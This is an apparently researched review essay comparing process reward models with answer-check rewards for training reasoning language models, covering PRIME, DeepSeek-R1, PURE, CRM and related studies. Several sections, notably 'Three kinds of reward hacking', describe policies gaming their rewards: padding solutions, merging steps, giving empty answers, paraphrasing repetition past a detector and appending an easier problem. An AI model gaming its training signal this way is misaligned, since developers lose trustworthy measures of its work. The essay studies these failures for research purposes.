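PRIME improved the average under all four algorithms, which is good evidence that the effect is not specific to one of them. However, some of the differences rest on very few problems. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 questions, and two more correct answers there account for over half of the gain under GRPO. In a longer experiment of 800 updates, PRIME led RLOO by 3.7%, and by 4.4% with 16 solutions per problem.

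### What PRIME's token rewards add

The cancelling sum from the theory of reward shaping applies here too, and it casts doubt on the name "process reward". In the REINFORCE version, without discounting, the advantage of token t is the answer check's result c plus all token rewards from t to the end. The intermediate totals cancel:

$$A_t = c + \sum_{s \ge t} r_s = c + r(y) - q_{t-1}$$

The last term depends only on text written before the token, so it is a baseline and does not change the average update. The remaining terms are the answer check and r(y), the learned score for the whole solution. On average, PRIME therefore trains the policy on two outcome rewards, and the step-level part can only reduce noise. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. That guarantee holds here only if r(y) reproduces the answer check, because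 r(y) is the potential at the end of a solution and differs between solutions.

In one relevant experiment, they used q only as a baseline, with advantage c − q_{t−1}. This version averaged 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for plain REINFORCE and 37.8% for PRIME's usual form. The researchers conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value models. However, the formulas for the baseline-only version and PRIME's usual form differ only by r(y), an outcome score. Gao and colleagues had found that an ORM's score added nothing to the answer check, but their ORM was fixed, whereas PRIME's learns throughout training. The baseline-only run may also have suffered from a mismatch of scale. Unlike a probability of success, q can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so subtracting it from a result of 0 or 1 could add noise, whereas r(y) and q are on the same scale.

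The case for updating the PRM is stronger. Cui and colleagues first trained a separate PRM on 500,000 additional examples, then used it in two runs, keeping it frozen in one and updating it in the other. The frozen PRM was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones at first but became steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated PRM became better, and the policy trained with it ended with higher reward and test accuracy. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative training had suggested that updating helps, but each round there also reset the reference model, whereas Cui and colleagues changed only whether the PRM was updated.

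Surprisingly, a PRM that started from the policy's own fine-tuned model did better than one trained in advance. The size of the PRM made little difference. With a 7B policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. In this setting, recent data from the policy itself seem to matter more than the strength of the reward model. Wang and colleagues had recommended a reward model stronger than the policy.

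### Later tests of PRIME and VinePPO

According to its code repository (PRIME, 2025), PRIME was first released in January 2025 and added to veRL, an open training library, in March, which made it easy for other groups to try. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) tests PRIME and other methods on tasks in which a model acts over many turns, and notes that PRIME works only with binary outcome rewards.

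Cui and colleagues reran VinePPO, using RhoMath 1.1B and MATH. After 96 updates, PRIME had an accuracy of 18.8% and VinePPO 18.4%, a difference of two problems out of 500. PRIME took 1.22 hours and VinePPO took 13.94. The rerun confirms how slow generating fresh completions can be, but it had no answer-check arm, so it does not test VinePPO's advantage over PPO.

They also compared PRIME with DeepScaleR, a published training run on a small reasoning model. PRIME reached about the same training accuracy as DeepScaleR's first stage in a third of the updates. This comparison is less exact, because the researchers had to estimate DeepScaleR's curve from a figure in a blog post. PRIME scored 32.1% on AIME 2024, and DeepScaleR's first stage scored 33.9%.

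### Counting the cost

In these studies, "sample efficiency" refers to the number of updates or the number of solutions the policy trains on. It excludes solutions generated only to produce labels or value estimates, as well as the computation used for scoring.

| Method | Level to match | Fewer updates | Extra completions | Less elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV, Gemma 2B | test accuracy with the answer check | about 6 times | about 6 million, before training | not reported |
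| VinePPO, RhoMath 1.1B | PPO's best test accuracy | 9 times | 9 from the start of each step | 3.0 times |
| VinePPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | PPO's best test accuracy | 2.8 times | 9 from the start of each step | 1.51 times |
| PRIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLOO's training reward | 2.5 times | none | about 2 times |

PRIME's gain is the simplest to calculate because the method samples no additional solutions, so the 2.5-fold gain applies to sampled solutions as well as to updates. An update takes 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, almost entirely because the PRM has to be trained as well. That is 28% longer, although Cui and colleagues report 24%. PRIME needs 40% as many updates as RLOO and each takes 1.28 times as long, so training takes 51% of the time. In the DeepScaleR experiment, PRIME's updates took only about 18% longer, because generating long solutions took up more of each update.

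VinePPO needs fewer updates than PPO because it generates far more text for each one. For a solution of ten equal steps, nine completions from the start of each step add up to the length of about 50 full solutions. Even with one-ninth as many updates, VinePPO would generate more than five times as much text as PPO. It is still faster because modern software generates text quickly and in parallel, while training on that text is slow. It also saves memory, since PPO's value network needs 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

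Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same number of training solutions, so they did not test GRPO with larger groups that matched VinePPO's generation budget. Larger groups would also have reduced noise, but they would have required more training on each batch.

Most of the computation for a PAV happens before reinforcement learning. For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the value of each from 20 completions, or about 6 million completions per policy. The 2B policy's reinforcement learning run had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts solutions, the run used 320,000 solutions, and finishing in a sixth of the iterations saves about 270,000 of them.

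Completions take less computation than training solutions because no model trains on them, so a count of arithmetic operations is fairer. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. If the completions and partial solutions average half the length of a full solution, and the 2B model is the prover, then labelling the data and training the 9-billion-parameter verifier takes roughly four times as much computation as the faster 2B run saves, and 1.6 times as much as the faster 9B run saves. Both policies did best with the same prover, so one verifier could serve both, and the two savings together would almost equal the computation needed to produce it.

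The estimate is rough. It leaves out the extra runs needed to choose α and the higher final accuracy, which training with the answer check might never have reached. A developer who reuses a verifier for many runs could see a net saving, provided the verifier stays useful as the policies improve.

The correction to GRPO by Sullivan and Koller brought a saving similar to PRIME's, with no second model to train.

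## DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to outcome rewards in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained its reasoning by checking its final answers and set PRMs aside. Less than a year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had reported better results from process supervision than from outcome supervision. The two papers share some authors. Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, co-led the creation of R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

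### Training R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The researchers did not first fine-tune it on written solutions. They trained it with GRPO on 26,000 mathematics questions and on problems in programming, science and logic, using two rewards:

- an accuracy reward, which in mathematics was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, and in programming depended on passing a set of tests
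- a format reward for placing the reasoning between a pair of markers

Neither reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January report. A later, expanded version lists 77.9% for the trained model. Taking the most common answer among 64 solutions raised the January figure to 86.7%. Solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward, and the model increasingly checked and revised its work. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after about 8,000 updates. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000.

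An answer check was therefore enough to train a strong reasoner, at least from a capable starting model. In early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve, and the models began to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. When the starting model rarely succeeds, few of GRPO's groups contain a right solution to learn from. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will produce at least one right solution in 93% of groups of 16, compared with 15% of groups for a model that solves it 1% of the time. Training could still work on a small model, however. After about 10,000 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

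### DeepSeek's reasons against PRMs

Guo and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. One is that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Each line of a grade-school word problem can count as a step, but R1-Zero's text is harder to divide. In one published example, an intermediate version of the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares the equation twice, expands the result into a fourth-degree equation, then stops and starts again from the original. The abandoned algebra is correct, so a scorer could treat it as several valid steps or as one failed attempt, and the choice would change the reward. A policy can also exploit the boundaries between steps. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the policy put a whole solution inside one step.

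The next reason is that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Human labelling does not scale, and automatic labelling may not be good enough. The researchers do not elaborate, but their explanation of why value networks struggle with long reasoning also applies here. A long solution may later revise or contradict its early steps, so a partial solution does not reliably predict the result.

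Automatic labels have the same weakness, because they measure whether the right answer is still reachable. Suppose the completer succeeds 95% of the time after a correct step and 90% of the time after an incorrect one, because it usually corrects the mistake. With eight completions per step, the hard label will almost always be 1 for both steps. The soft labels differ by 0.05 on average, which is less than the standard error of either estimate.

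Labelling also takes far more computation as solutions lengthen. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while the full responses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, averaged 711 tokens. If steps stay the same length, a solution 12 times as long has 12 times as many steps to label, and each completion is also 12 times as long. Labelling the solution then requires generating about 150 times as much text.

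DeepSeek's remaining reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes resources and complicates the training process. The padding in Gao and colleagues' experiments supports the concern, but "inevitably" is too strong. With suitable limits on the step scores, their policies trained for five epochs without collapsing. PRIME retrained its PRM at every update with modest overhead. Both sets of runs used much smaller models, though, and left less time for reward hacking to emerge.

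This last objection applies to any learned reward, and Guo and colleagues rejected both ORMs and PRMs for R1-Zero on the same grounds. Their decision was at least as much about using rules instead of learned scorers as about rewarding outcomes instead of steps.

### A report of experience

Guo and colleagues published no comparison of training with and without a PRM. They give no accuracy figures for their PRM runs and do not state the PRM's size, the source of its labels or its weight in the reward. They write that its advantages were limited compared with the extra computation it required. This could mean that the PRM helped too little to justify the computation, or that it did not help at all.

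The DeepSeek-R1 paper does show a curve of reward hacking, but for a reward model that scores whole responses for helpfulness, not individual steps. The reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. This supports the general warning about learned rewards but provides little evidence about step scores in particular.

Another of their experiments, more relevant to step-level credit, compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model and rewards based on the answers. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much a token's advantage relies on the value network's later estimates. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final result minus the estimate at that token. At 0.95, a common default, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of only 0.6%, so most of the credit depends on changes in the estimates along the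 way. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly matched it at 1, probably because the intermediate estimates were poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues had measured such estimates and found them inaccurate. Inaccurate step-level credit can therefore be worse than none, although the experiment did not involve a PRM.

The report of failure still deserves some weight because several of the researchers had promoted process supervision and had reason to want it to work, and their model was far larger than any in the controlled experiments. But the report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they tested a version with the known defects corrected or one that still rewarded padding.

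### What changed after DeepSeekMath

The two DeepSeek papers differ in much more than their conclusions:

| | *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison (2024) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.3 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active per token |
| Tasks | mathematics | mathematics, programming, science, logic |
| Solutions | short worked solutions | thousands of tokens, with revisions |
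| Outcome reward | learned ORM | answer check and program tests |
| Evidence on PRMs | training curves for both arms | a description, without figures |

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that the outcome reward changed from an ORM to an answer check. A PRM that beats an ORM may still add little to an answer check, so the two results need not conflict. Gao and colleagues had found that PRMs brought only small gains over an answer check with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the advantage shrank even in models much smaller than R1-Zero.

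Longer solutions probably made the labels less informative and more expensive. Longer training would also have given the policy more time to exploit a fixed PRM.

The effect of model size is less clear. A larger policy solves more problems at the start, which makes an outcome reward more informative. It may also be harder to supervise, since a developer training its largest model may have no stronger one to use as the PRM. DeepSeek changed all these factors at once, so we cannot tell from its two papers how much each contributed.

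### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

A PRM would be less useful if training on answers also taught the policy to recognise bad steps. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested this with ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a solution and must find the earliest error or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. The average scores over four sets of mathematics problems included:

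| Model | Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning without step labels | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 83.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation of R1's outputs | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary instruction tuning | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Lightman and colleagues' human step labels | 56.5 |
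| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | automatic step labels | 31.5 |

The two leading reasoning models in the table judged steps better than every PRM that Feng and colleagues tested, but the comparison favours the reasoning models. R1 is much larger than any of the PRMs, and a reasoning model can write a long analysis before judging a step, whereas these PRMs produce scores directly. R1's training also went beyond outcome rewards, since DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples and used learned rewards for helpfulness. The score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shows that a model can learn much of the skill by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own.

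Feng and colleagues' own training run is a more direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO and a rule-based reward. Final-answer accuracy and ProcessBench scores rose together on all four problem sets. On GSM8K and MATH, the model's ability to judge steps improved sharply in the first 80 updates, faster than its accuracy. Some of that early improvement may reflect the base model learning to follow the test's instructions. The experiment also cannot show whether outcome or process rewards teach the skill better, because it did not include a second run with process rewards.

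The researchers also found that models judge solutions better on problems they can solve themselves. From their counts, R1 gave correct verdicts on 82% of the problems it solved and 69% of those it failed. They take this as a sign that the two skills are linked, but difficulty may explain part of the link, since a hard problem is harder both to solve and to grade.

They then used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among QwQ-32B's and R1's solutions to three sets of competition problems. With 64 solutions per problem, it was exactly as accurate as majority voting for both models on all three sets. Letting each model grade its own solutions did somewhat better. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 86.7% with majority voting to 90.0% with self-grading, a gain of one problem out of 30.

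Self-grading worked poorly on the hardest problems. On one Chinese olympiad problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which only two were correct. R1 approved 34 of its 64 solutions to another problem, and all of them were wrong. A policy trained on these grades would receive high rewards for many of its mistakes. Feng and colleagues suggest joint training with fine-grained process supervision as one possible remedy, so they still see a possible use for step labels.

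### DeepSeekMath-V2's rewards for whole proofs

Checking the final answer does not work when the task is to write a proof. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine. In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues returned to a learned reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* so they could train on proofs. They report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws.

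Their verifier is a language model that reads a proof, writes an analysis of any problems, and gives one score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to match scores from mathematical experts. Because a verifier could invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn full reward for a correct low score, they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, without making the scores less accurate.

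The verifier's analysis covers individual steps, but the reward is a single number for the whole proof. This reward depends on the reasoning, as a process reward does, and is given only at the end, like an outcome reward. The method therefore does not need to divide a proof into steps, and adding steps does not in itself raise the reward.

The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of it. The total reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the accuracy and honesty of the assessment. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the policy assesses it accurately, but it earns nothing if the policy rates it as perfect. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

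As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with flaws that the verifier could miss in a single reading. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier between rounds, although the need for such retraining had counted against PRMs in R1's development. To label the new proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

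The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results do not rely on the verifier's own scores. The model needed a large search to get these results, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. Its success shows that a learned judge of reasoning can work as a reward. The paper includes no comparison model trained on step scores, so it does not show whether they would work better.

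### Published practice and the case for process rewards

By late 2025, rewarding a model for matching the known final answer had become "the conventional approach" in mathematics, according to Shao and colleagues. Feng and colleagues list R1, Kimi k1.5, QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero as strong reasoning models trained without process-level supervision. They also list Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models trained purely by reinforcement learning, but they cite Anthropic's 2023 announcement of Claude, which predates that model and so cannot document its training. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential".

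This is reasonable evidence of what open developers did in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what companies with private training methods did. Popularity is also a poor measure of merit here, because an answer check takes little compute and is easy to add to a training run. Developers would have reason to prefer it even if a good PRM brought a modest gain. Research on process rewards continued into 2026 with methods such as *Cliff*.

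R1-Zero's success leaves open the possibility that process rewards could have helped. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their failures do not imply that PRMs are incapable of producing effective reasoning models. Their objections also apply less to some newer methods. PRIME needs no definition of a step, and VinePPO has no learned scorer to exploit, although generating its fresh completions would take a great deal of compute for solutions thousands of tokens long.

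PRIME roughly halved training time in its main experiment. The same saving on R1-Zero would have been about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 at DeepSeek's prices. But PRIME's experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written solutions, and the gain might shrink or disappear in a much larger model. Testing this would take two runs at R1-Zero's scale, one with step scores and one without. DeepSeek has published results only for the run without them.

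## Training on process rewards without an answer check

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs partly because its researchers expected a policy to exploit any learned reward. Yet in 2025 several groups tried training on step scores alone, with no program checking the answers. If this worked, developers could train models on problems whose answers nobody knows. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such method, PURE, in April and appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

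### A solution is worth its worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse of PRM training on adding up step scores, because the sum favours whatever kind of step the PRM scores highly. They illustrate this with a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number, taken from their own training. The PRM scored the first three steps, which only explain the approach, between 0.75 and 0.99. The calculation that follows contains several errors, which the PRM scored negatively. When the scores were summed, the three explanatory steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six steps of the calculation had negative returns, even one that the PRM had scored 0.90. The update therefore made the model more likely to explain and less likely to calculate.

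Clip and Delta limit the sum, whereas PURE abandons it. When researchers use a PRM to rank finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score, and PURE applies the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. Cheng and colleagues call this min-form credit assignment. To avoid rewriting the training code, they approximate it by transforming the scores before the usual summation:

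$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and the weights in a solution add up to 1. The smaller the temperature T, the more of the weight goes to the worst step. With T = 0.1, the value in their main runs, a three-step solution with an error in the middle works out as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
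| PRM's score | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return, sum form | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformed score | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Return, min form | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

In the sum form, even the faulty step has a positive return. If the policy adds another opening step that scores 0.9, the return from the start of the solution rises to 1.9 in the sum form. In the min form it stays at −0.5, so padding doesn't increase the return.

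### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. Their experiments therefore test how to use step scores, not whether automatic labels are good enough. The PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was good at finding errors, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench.

They trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a leave-one-out baseline as in RLOO. One arm received only the answer check and another only the PRM's scores. A third received the PRM's scores on every problem and the answer check on a random tenth of them. The accuracies with greedy decoding, in per cent, were:

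| Model and reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: **Qwen2.5-7B** | 71.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 52.5 | 38.6 |
| Answer check | 75.6 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 |
| Process rewards | 76.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| Both | 80.4 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 47.6 |
| Starting model: **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
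| Answer check | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Process rewards | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Both | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| Starting model: **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 61.4 | 23.5 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Answer check | 74.2 | 27.9 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 40.6 |
| Process rewards | 75.2 | 26.5 | 36.4 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| Both | 76.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 43.3 |

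(Cheng and colleagues print an average of 49.3 for process rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores beside it average 48.3.)

Every model in the table that was trained with process rewards used the min form. With the sum form, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

With the min form, process rewards alone roughly matched the answer check. They were 1.8 points ahead for one model, level for another and 0.3 points behind for the third. The process-only runs also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, even though they used half the learning rate of the others. But that figure leaves out the work of scoring every solution with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and of collecting the human labels.

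The combined reward had the best average for all three models, but its most quoted result, 82.5% on AMC 2023, comes from a benchmark with only 40 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 33 of them correctly when trained with the combined reward, and 24 with each of the other two rewards. Without that benchmark, the combined reward's average lead over the answer check for this model shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. When Zhang and colleagues later tested PURE with both rewards, it scored 70.0% on AMC 2023.

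The table also reports the best checkpoint from each run. This favours a policy that peaks and then collapses, as the process-only policies did.

### Three kinds of reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues sort the failures they observed into three kinds. In one, the policy produces reasoning about a problem without solving it, which the sum form encourages. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one such policy wrote seven steps about which identities to use and how to combine the results, but never substituted any numbers or gave an answer.

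In another failure, the policy wrote the whole solution as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the training code uses to separate steps. The researchers traced this to an early version of their baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. A solution with more steps therefore had more subtracted than one with fewer steps and the same total reward. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length allowed, which is the same for every solution. Rahman and colleagues' policy also learned to write one-step solutions, but for a different reason.

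The remaining failure is an answer with no reasoning at all, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for an opening line can't reflect that nothing follows. A harmless remark contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score. The min form may make this worse, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which makes a very short solution the safest. Every run on process rewards alone eventually failed in this way. In the plotted run, the failure began at training step 270, when the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that algorithmic changes can delay this kind of hacking but not prevent it.

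Adding the answer check did not always prevent collapse either. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that used both rewards, with the weight of the process rewards doubled, accuracy collapsed suddenly at step 365. Wrong solutions had been getting longer and more repetitive for some time without doing much harm. The first highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared at step 361. They passed the answer check, the PRM did not give them lower scores, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself. Giving such solutions no reward for the correct answer hardly helped, because the repetition detector looked for repeated strings of text and the policy learned to repeat the same content in different words.

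### Conditional Reward Modeling

In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which changes what the PRM predicts instead of how training combines its scores. The model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the one where the solution goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. "Going wrong" means reaching a state from which the solution can no longer arrive at the right answer. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

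$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k)$$

and the reward for the step is log(1 − h_t). Suppose the model puts the risk of going wrong at 5%, 60% and 10% in three successive steps. The solution's chance of being sound falls from 0.95 to 0.38 and then 0.34, and the rewards are −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11. Most of the penalty lands on the second step.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. Training raises the final value of S for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong answers, where it also teaches the model to locate the first bad step. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the model chose correctly 56.6% of the time with all of these step labels and 38.2% with none. Soundness still depends on the final answer in this design, because every step of a solution with a right answer is treated as sound, even if two errors cancelled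 out.

In reinforcement learning, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the final S. The return from step k is therefore

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \log(1-h_t) = \log S_T - \log S_{k-1}$$

where T is the last step. As with PRIME, the second term is only a baseline, so on average the policy learns from a prediction of the outcome, and the division into steps can only reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, but the shaping guarantee does not apply here, because without the answer check there is no original reward to preserve. A run that gave log S once, at the end, would have shown whether the step rewards mattered, but the paper does not include one.

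The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 57,000 problems and compared CRM with PURE, an ordinary PRM and PQM, a model that learns to rank the steps of a solution against one another. The ordinary PRM and PQM are the two whose reward rose while accuracy fell and the text filled with repetition. The first version of the paper reported that CRM performed on par with training on the answer check, but its table of benchmark scores left that comparison out. Zhang and colleagues added it for the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026:

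| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| PURE, process rewards only | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 36.9 |
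| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 | 36.6 |

Models trained with CRM scored higher than those trained with the answer check on all six benchmarks, but the results are stronger evidence that CRM matches the answer check than that it beats it. CRM's average lead of 4.9 points is misleading because most of it comes from the two AIME exams and AMC 2023, which have 100 questions in total. On the three larger benchmarks, the lead was between 1.3 and 1.6 points. CRM's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3% when the researchers added the answer check to its reward, but this is a difference of three questions and probably reflects chance.

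It's unclear why CRM avoided the other kind of hacking, in which the model gives very short answers. S can only fall as a solution continues, so a sound solution that stops halfway scores at least as well as a complete one. The researchers tested two variants that take the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's or PQM's scores, which also makes padding worthless. Solution length collapsed in both, and accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 71.4%, about the same as the untrained model's in PURE's table. CRM stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more precise credit assignment, but that does not explain why the policy doesn't learn to end its solutions early.

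### Reward models trained without known answers

Rahman and colleagues avoided both the human labels used for PURE's PRM and the known answers behind the *Math-Shepherd* labels used for CRM's. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM to explain and judge each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when trained on this verdict alone, and 43.9% when trained on the answer check. Those scores use a single greedy answer per problem. Averaging over 16 samples, which is less noisy, gives a similar lead of 3.7 points. On that measure, training with a PRM that judged the steps without explaining them scored 1.2 points below training with the answer check.

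The successful reward was a single verdict at the end, like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rather than a sum of step scores. In early runs, the policy still exploited it by attempting the problem and then appending a different problem that it could already solve. The PRM judged the appended one and gave full reward, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

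Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used no separate judge. Their method inserts a plus sign after each step of a solution and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. It scores about 13 solutions at once, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A PRM built on the same 14-billion-parameter model then learns to pick the most plausible error positions. They also trained a supervised version on human labels and used both PRMs in PURE's published code, with three random seeds each.

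The supervised PRM did much worse than PURE's results would suggest. When it was the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, whereas PURE's run lasted 270. The policy collapsed too quickly for the researchers to report an accuracy. They also reported no results for the recipe behind PURE's best model, which adds answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Their process-only runs used twice PURE's learning rate, and their PRM started from a general model instead of a mathematical one. PURE's stability may therefore depend on such details as well as on the min form.

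The unsupervised PRM held up better. Average accuracies on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, in per cent, were:

| Model | Answer check | Unsupervised PRM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 |

Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without visible reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B began writing one-step answers after about 100 training steps, so its figure comes from the last checkpoint before that. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their PRM is more robust. Its average F1 on ProcessBench is about 48, nine points below that of PURE's PRM, so it isn't unusually accurate.

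In both studies the reward model was larger than the policy, so the gain over the answer check may partly come from the policy learning from a more capable model, which an answer check doesn't allow. This explanation fits Gadetsky and colleagues' experiment, where the gain was largest for the smallest policy.

### What a match is worth

Where answers are known, a policy trained on a PRM has to learn faster or reach a higher final score than one trained on the answer check to justify using the PRM, because the answer check takes fewer resources and is harder to exploit. PURE's threefold reduction in training steps is the best argument for using a PRM, but training collapsed in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, so a developer can't count on getting the same reduction with a different PRM.

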